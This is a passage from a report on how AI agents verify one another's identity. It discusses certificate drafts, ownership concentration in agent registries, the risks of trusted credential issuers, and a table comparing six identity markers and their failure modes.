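Standards bodies have mostly treated agents like other running programs. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, would give each program a short-lived certificate after checking details such as its user account and a hash of its software package. The draft's security section still contained only the words "TODO Security" in April 2026, but Otsuka and colleagues report that the company Block uses the full set of underlying tools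 in production.

### Could the markers become too alike?

Crozier's paradox, in which common markers drive out rare ones, could have a counterpart among AI agents if they preferred to deal with others that run the same model. An agent on a popular model would find more partners, giving operators a reason to choose that model. Once 80% of agents ran it, learning that a stranger did too would provide only 0.3 bits of information, compared with 6.6 bits for a model that 1% of agents ran. This is an inference from the biology.

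Private keys should not lose their variety in this way. Every operator can generate a new key at random, no receiver looks for a key like its own, and a common key would have no advantage. Operators can still reduce that variety by sharing keys for convenience, as nearly half of the organisations in the survey did. This involves no selection for common markers, and operators could reverse it by issuing new keys.

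The registries suggest a different problem, which is that a few owners can hold many names. Xiong and colleagues found that 1% of accounts owned 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9% of those on Base, but only 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain. Some of this concentration comes from platforms that register agents for other people. The figures cover a single period and do not show whether ownership or models are converging, but they mean that a receiver should not assume ten names are ten independent parties.

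Receivers might also come to rely on a few trusted credential issuers. Anyone who stole one issuer's signing key could then forge credentials that most receivers would accept. Otsuka and colleagues add that strict requirements lead receivers to reject true bearers, because some honest agents have owners who cannot afford the necessary systems. These agents then move to places where nobody checks credentials.

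The following table compares the six markers. The entries on copying are partly inferences from how each marker works.

| Marker | What it identifies | What a faker must pay or possess | Effect of copying | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing work or fee | Nobody; it shows only that someone paid | The same price as an honest agent | Each new name costs the same again, but copies can share a name | Swindlers pay whenever admission is worth more than the price |
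| Deposit | Whoever has money at risk | The deposit, and a good chance of escaping detection | One deposit can back many frauds unless it grows with the business | The judge misses frauds or penalises honest agents |
| Hardware attestation | The program running on a machine | A genuine chip running the approved program, or a chip's secret key | Copies on genuine chips produce the same hash | The approved program follows harmful instructions |
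| Private key | Whoever can use the key | The key, or control of an agent that can use it | Every copy that has the key passes | Theft, sharing or hijacking |
| Reputation | The record attached to a name | A respected name or false reviews | Copies can build up spare names and review one another | Names and reviews are cheap |
| Behavioural style | Roughly, the model and its instructions | Examples to imitate, or the same model and instructions | A full copy has the same style | Impostors imitate it, and true agents change |
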